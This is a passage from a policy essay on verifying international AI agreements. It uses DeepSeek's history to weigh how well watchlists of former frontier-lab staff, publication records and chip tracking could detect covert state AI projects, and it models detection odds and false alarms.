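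Two people are a very small sample of the new staff, though, and the lack of reports about the others means less than it did in 2024, when outsiders could check the short author lists name by name. An engineer who joins in October 2026 to maintain servers may not appear on a paper for a year, if ever, and newspapers are unlikely to notice. Someone who had spent three years keeping Anthropic's paid service running would be an excellent candidate for one of Cui's 150 posts and very hard for outsiders to spot. DeepSeek can also afford such people now. Its requirement that staff be able to work in Chinese would exclude many employees of the American labs, but not those who grew up in China.

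If such a recruit were found, that would matter for judging V4's successors, but it would not change the history of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek finished more than a year before this hiring began.

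## What the case means for tracking former frontier-lab staff

As far as the public record shows, a government that looked for new developers only by following former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have missed DeepSeek. This is a weakness in tracking former staff, but it does not undermine the published plans for verifying an AI agreement, because they do not depend on such tracking.

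### What researchers have proposed

Most proposals for enforcing international AI agreements treat people as sources of information and do not follow their careers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals. Five included protection for whistleblowers and four included interviews or human intelligence, but only two included monitoring where researchers work. Both came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California.

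*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, covers tracking experts in one short entry. It estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, and suggests checking that they are not working on secret national projects. Its reason is that a country would find it very hard to build an advanced chip industry without them. That may well be true, but DeepSeek's history is not evidence either way, because DeepSeek bought its chips.

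The other is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under its Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with domestic researchers working close to banned topics and penalises anyone who does banned research. An international body could check on this by arranging for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, by monitoring where researchers work, and by placing auditors inside high-risk organisations.

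The employment check would cover anyone who used to work on a restricted topic or now works in an adjacent area, regardless of employer. A doctoral student training language models at Peking University could well be covered without ever having worked at OpenAI. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Unlike a watchlist, that approach also gives experts a reason to stay in view.

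Scher's later catalogue of 28 mechanisms no longer lists employment monitoring separately. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Intelligence gathering could include looking for signs of hiring, so career information would still be useful as one clue among several.

Tracking former frontier-lab staff would also help inspectors interview the right people. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a developer's account of its staff against publication records and social media, and testing whether each person knows what someone in that job should know. If the developer left people out or sent impostors, a member of the group could report the deception.

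The DeepSeek case is more troubling for methods that start from a register of AI companies, because High-Flyer's main business was trading shares when it bought 10,000 AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to evade each of its ten methods. For example, a violator could avoid whistleblowers by keeping the organisation small, and avoid inspections of AI developers by doing the work in an organisation that has not registered as one.

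### How many experts there are

Any plan to monitor researchers depends on how many there are. Scher and colleagues give estimates for progressively wider groups:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Probably hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
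| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The smallest figure largely reflects a common belief in the field. Scher and colleagues support it with a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. His estimate is a useful measure of reputation, but the head of an American lab answering the same question in 2023 would have named almost no one at DeepSeek.

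The figure of 5,000 is better supported. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names on the reports of six developers, then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot supplied 544 of the names, or 20 per cent. A watchlist of these 5,000 people would therefore include DeepSeek's current staff and be much broader than a list of former frontier-lab staff.

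However, those names come from finished models. The same count in mid-2023 would have included nobody at DeepSeek, which had not yet published a language model. A list drawn from developers' reports can help track people who have already succeeded, including any who leave for a covert project, but it cannot identify who will succeed next.

### Could the United States have delayed DeepSeek?

In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, an essay mainly about protecting American AI experts from foreign governments, Frazier (2025) briefly reasoned that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring 50 of its researchers and impeding their return to China. The figure came from the Hoover Institution's finding that about a quarter of some 200 DeepSeek researchers had spent time at American institutions. Frazier did not endorse the tactic, but used it to illustrate how much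 a small group can matter.

The remark combines monitoring the researchers with stopping them from leaving. Monitoring would have let the American government know where they went, but only stopping them from leaving could have caused a delay.

Neither was practical at the time. The list of 50 exists because DeepSeek published its authors' names, and nobody could have compiled it before the company existed. A researcher who went home in 2019 looked like any other Chinese researcher going home, so officials would have had to stop many people to be sure of stopping the right ones. Some of the 50 had probably never been to the United States, since the underlying data mix up people with the same name.

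Even if officials had identified the right people, DeepSeek might have replaced them. The researchers whom the R1 paper credits with its main steps seem to have trained mostly in mainland China or Hong Kong. Frazier's point would be stronger if there were evidence that a genuine returnee had done work nobody else at the company could do. One may have, but the published counts do not show it.

The idea does work in one respect. If an intelligence service had already been following those 50 people for some other reason, it would have seen dozens of them join a hedge fund's new AI company within two years, which would have been a very clear signal. Without such a reason, it would have had difficulty knowing whom to follow.

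### The chance that a watchlist gives an alert

A simple calculation shows how much the chance of detecting a covert project depends on who is on the watchlist. Suppose the project has N staff, each with probability q of being on the list. If a listed person joins, monitors notice with probability d, perhaps because the person left a known job for no visible reason.

The chance that monitors notice any one employee is q × d, so the chance that they miss that employee is 1 − qd. If the cases are independent, the chance that they miss all N is (1 − qd)ᴺ. The chance of at least one alert is therefore

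1 − (1 − qd)ᴺ

DeepSeek started with about 150 people (N = 150). If 2 per cent of them are on the list (q = 0.02) and monitors notice half of the listed recruits (d = 0.5), then qd is 0.01 and the chance of an alert is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent.

An alert is useful, but a government that has signed an agreement will usually see no alert and want to know how reassured it should be. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a covert project of this kind. The last column of the table shows how far that estimate should fall if the watchlist produces nothing, leaving false alarms aside:

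| Share of staff on the list (q) | Average number of listed staff | Chance of an alert | Chance of a covert project after no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 78% | 2.4% |
| 0.2% | 0.3 | 14% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

For the top row, the chance that a project exists and the list misses it is 0.10 × 0.22, or 0.022. The chance that there is no project is 0.90. The first figure is 2.4 per cent of their sum, 0.922.

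The absence of an alert is good evidence that the rival is complying if a banned project would include three listed people, but it is no evidence if the project would include none. A better intelligence service can raise d from 0.5 to 0.9, but that makes no difference when q is zero.

The values of q and d are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. Assuming independence also overstates the monitors' chance of detecting the team. If a state gives all its recruits the same cover story and the story holds, monitors will miss all of them, and adding more listed people to the team will hardly raise the risk of detection.

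As far as anyone knows, DeepSeek belongs in the bottom row if the list covers only the three frontier labs. A list that also covered former employees of large corporate AI labs would have included at least Yu Wu, who came from Microsoft. With one listed person, the chance of an alert is d, or 50 per cent. Adding long-term interns would have put Daya Guo on the list too and raised the chance to 75 per cent.

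### Why a covert project would avoid people on the list

Estimating q from the staff of open AI companies, many of which have hired from big labs, would make the watchlist look better than it is. An open company hires anyone useful, but the director of a covert project has a strong reason to avoid frontier-lab alumni entirely if he or she expects foreign monitors to follow them. The director can also guess most of the names on the watchlist, because the labs have published many of them.

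DeepSeek's history mainly adds evidence of how much a project loses by going without former frontier-lab staff. Before V3 and R1, a government could reasonably have hoped that a team without any of them would fail or take many years. DeepSeek's papers suggest that an experienced recruit would have saved it months. A director may therefore think it worth giving up three such people to avoid a 78 per cent chance of an alert.

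The list could still be worth having, because a delay of months can matter. If an agreement is meant to give governments warning before a rival gets too far ahead, slowing the rival helps in itself. But the government would have to rely on the list for delay rather than detection.

Hiring beginners also creates risks for a covert project. DeepSeek could advertise its vacancies and choose from many applicants, but a covert project cannot advertise its real purpose. If it approached people privately and one in three accepted, hiring 150 would leave 300 people who had declined and might talk about it. Scher suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a covert project, making it risky for researchers to accept a stranger's offer.

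A state could avoid some of this by assigning people to the work, or by telling them what it was only after they joined. It could also hire through an ordinary-looking employer. A quantitative fund that hires dozens of young mathematicians and programmers attracts no particular attention, and its staff might not know for some time what they were working towards.

Beginners also need more computing power, because they learn by running experiments whose results an experienced colleague might already know. Barnett found that many new methods needed little hardware, but that applies to individual ideas, and a team that has to learn how to combine them needs much more. Avoiding former frontier-lab staff therefore makes a project harder to find by tracking people but somewhat easier to find by tracking chips.

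How much easier depends on the size of the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities with about 10,000 or more H100s mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection would be mainly by satellite, because these facilities need distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

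High-Flyer's 10,000 older A100s had roughly the computing power of 3,300 H100s, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Both clusters are well below the size that can be found reliably by satellite. Purchase records might have revealed them, since Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But a project of DeepSeek's size could well fall in the range where chip monitoring is weakest and governments would most want information from people. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so human sources and physical evidence become scarcer together.

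### What longer lists cost

The obvious response to a low q is a longer list, but that also produces more false alarms, because people drop out of sight for many innocent reasons. They fall ill, have children, retire, join an unannounced start-up, or move to a company that does not publish.

Suppose this happens to 1 per cent of the people on a list each year. A list of 5,000 would then produce 50 false alarms a year, and a list of 70,000 would produce 700, or nearly two a day. If a covert project set off one alert that year, it would be one of 51 alerts on the shorter list or one of 701 on the longer one.

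One per cent may be too low. Within fifteen months of R1's release, one of its 18 core contributors left for an undisclosed employer, a rate of about 4 per cent a year. One departure is too few for a reliable estimate, and a government might identify the employer from sources that journalists cannot consult. But at 4 per cent, the longer list would produce 2,800 false alarms a year. The rate could be higher still among people who attend conferences, since many are students who later leave research.

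A false alarm over an unexplained year off could also lead officials to question someone's former colleagues, delay their visa or search their private messages. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A list of 70,000 people would give them far more opportunity to do so than a list of a few hundred.

Looking for clusters of disappearances would reduce the number of alerts. Suppose 60 per cent of a 150-person project came from the list of 70,000, and monitors noticed half of these people disappear. They would get 45 real alerts and 700 false ones. Analysts could ignore isolated disappearances and investigate only when, for example, ten people from related research groups dropped out of sight within a few months.

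Looking for clusters would probably detect a careless project, but a careful one would hire gradually from many places and give people different cover jobs. Clusters can also have innocent explanations, as with the recent departures from ByteDance's Seed team. Still, the best argument for a long list is that it can reveal clusters, which a count of individual alerts would miss.

### Would another list have caught DeepSeek?

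A government could also choose people by something other than their employer, and several such lists would have included many of DeepSeek's staff.

Published papers are the easiest source. A catalogue of people who publish on AI would have included many of DeepSeek's researchers, although some of their papers came out after they joined. The engineers who ran High-Flyer's cluster would have been harder to find because they had published little about it.

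Chinese university records would have caught almost everyone, along with vast numbers of people who will never train a language model.

Competition medals would have been more selective. Given DeepSeek's reported preference for gold medallists, a list of recent winners at Chinese universities might have included a good share of the early recruits. But most medallists go into ordinary software jobs, finance or academic work, and a medal doesn't show what someone is doing with their ability.

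These lists are harder to evade than a list of frontier-lab alumni. A covert project can do without three people from OpenAI, but it would suffer badly if it had to exclude everyone who had published a good paper, won a medal or attended a leading university. Because these lists cover so many more people, they also produce more false alarms and take more work to run. No choice of names removes this trade-off, but combining lists would help. Someone with a medal, a paper on language models and a new job at an organisation with thousands of chips deserves more attention than someone with only one of these.

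Anyone who had taken DeepSeek seriously could have followed its progress from public sources, without a list of people. High-Flyer announced its plans, Liang discussed its chips and hiring in an interview soon afterwards, and DeepSeek recruited openly and named its papers' authors.

DeepSeek worked openly, which limits what the case can show about covert projects. It proved that a team can manage without frontier-lab alumni, but it never had to find and train staff while also keeping them quiet. Its openness probably also helped it recruit, because ambitious students like to publish. A covert project would have to attract them with something else, such as money, appeals to patriotism or access to chips.

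### How unusual DeepSeek is

Most other new companies that came near the frontier had the connections DeepSeek lacked. One researcher from Google DeepMind and two from Meta founded the French developer Mistral in 2023. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked at Google Brain and at Facebook's AI lab while doing his doctorate in the United States. Stepfun and 01.AI also had founders or early staff from large corporate labs.

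A watchlist of former DeepMind staff would have picked up Mistral at once, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Adding former Google Brain staff, including people who had worked there as students, would have picked up Moonshot but still not DeepSeek.

Tracking alumni of frontier labs may catch roughly all but an occasional DeepSeek among new developers that operate openly, but it may work less well for covert projects. The open companies needed investors, and investors like founders with famous employers on their CVs. The number of alumni among founders therefore reflects who could raise money as well as who could do the work. Liang did not need to persuade investors because he had a hedge fund, and a government paying for a covert project would not need to persuade them either.

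The supply of experienced people has also changed since 2023. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, a large share of China's elite AI specialists emerged after ChatGPT, mostly in the country's large technology companies and private start-ups. Someone staffing a covert project in China could now look for experienced people at DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba or Moonshot. A list of only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff would miss nearly all of them, even if the skill of training large models still passed mainly from person to person. Adding the Chinese companies is an easy improvement, and Scher and colleagues already count three of them.

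### What the travel limits suggest

China's own government seems to have a good idea of who these people are. In March 2025 NDTV, citing The Information, reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key DeepSeek employees, especially those in research and development, to stop them leaving the country without approval. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the state had ordered this, or how many employees it affected.

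The practice then spread. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that other companies were asking top engineers and researchers to hand over their passports, sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. That September, The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* reported rules that allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some executives now needed permission to travel, and that Beijing planned to add more people to the list.

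These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and the government may be restricting some people only as a precaution. But anyone who restricts the travel of key staff must first decide who the key staff are. An employer or home government can do this much better than a foreign analyst with a catalogue of papers, because it knows what each person works on. It can include an engineer who has never published and leave out someone at an American hospital who shares a researcher's name.

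This makes the domestic agencies in Article IX look practical. If China joined an agreement and meant to keep it, it could probably draw up a list of its most important AI researchers quickly, and other countries could check the list against publications and interviews. But if China meant to break the agreement, it could leave out the people it had moved to a covert project, so foreign inspectors would need independent sources for at least some of the names.

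The travel limits would also make foreign monitoring harder. A Chinese researcher who stops attending conferences abroad might have joined a secret project or might not be allowed to travel. If the limits keep many researchers at home, a researcher's absence is much weaker evidence of secret work.

The travel rules would harm whistleblowers more directly. Scher suggests that countries offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families. That offer would help little if the researcher cannot leave, or if a spouse and children need official permission for even a short trip. Baker and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to require a developer to send relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby office that the inspectors control. A whistleblower would then not have to travel abroad or stand out by asking for a meeting. Any agreement with China would probably need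 such visits, or an exemption from the travel rules.

### Distillation and automated research

Two trends weaken every list of experts, including lists much better than one of frontier-lab alumni.

Distillation lets a team obtain some of what experts know without hiring them, though not the skill of running a large cluster. Several companies also publish the weights of near-frontier models, so a covert team could start from one and skip the first, most expensive stage of training. It would then need fewer people with the rarest experience and could more easily avoid hiring anyone on a watchlist.

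An agreement could limit this by restricting access to strong models and the release of new weights, but it could not recall weights people have already downloaded.

Research automation is the larger problem because it reduces N. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record how many AI researchers they employ and how widely their performance varies. If AI systems let a few people do most of the work, headcount could fall, and a widening performance gap between the best researchers and the others could be an early sign of this.

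A smaller team is harder to detect because it is likely to include fewer people on the list. If 2 per cent of staff are listed and d is still 0.5, a project of 150 people has a 78 per cent chance of setting off an alert, while a project of 15 has a 14 per cent chance. A project of 150 would also have a 14 per cent chance if only 0.2 per cent of its staff were listed. A team of 15 that avoids hiring anyone on the list sets off no alert.

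It would also have fewer potential whistleblowers, so automation weakens all the people-based methods to some extent, though not equally. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI systems could do all the engineering, some humans would remain, including the organisation's leaders and the staff who build and maintain its data centres. Any of them could report a violation or inadvertently reveal something in an interview.

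Scher argues that once AI systems are good enough at research, a covert project will need computing power but no human experts. The people who knew about it might then be managers, electricians and cooling technicians, none of whom would be on a list of AI experts.
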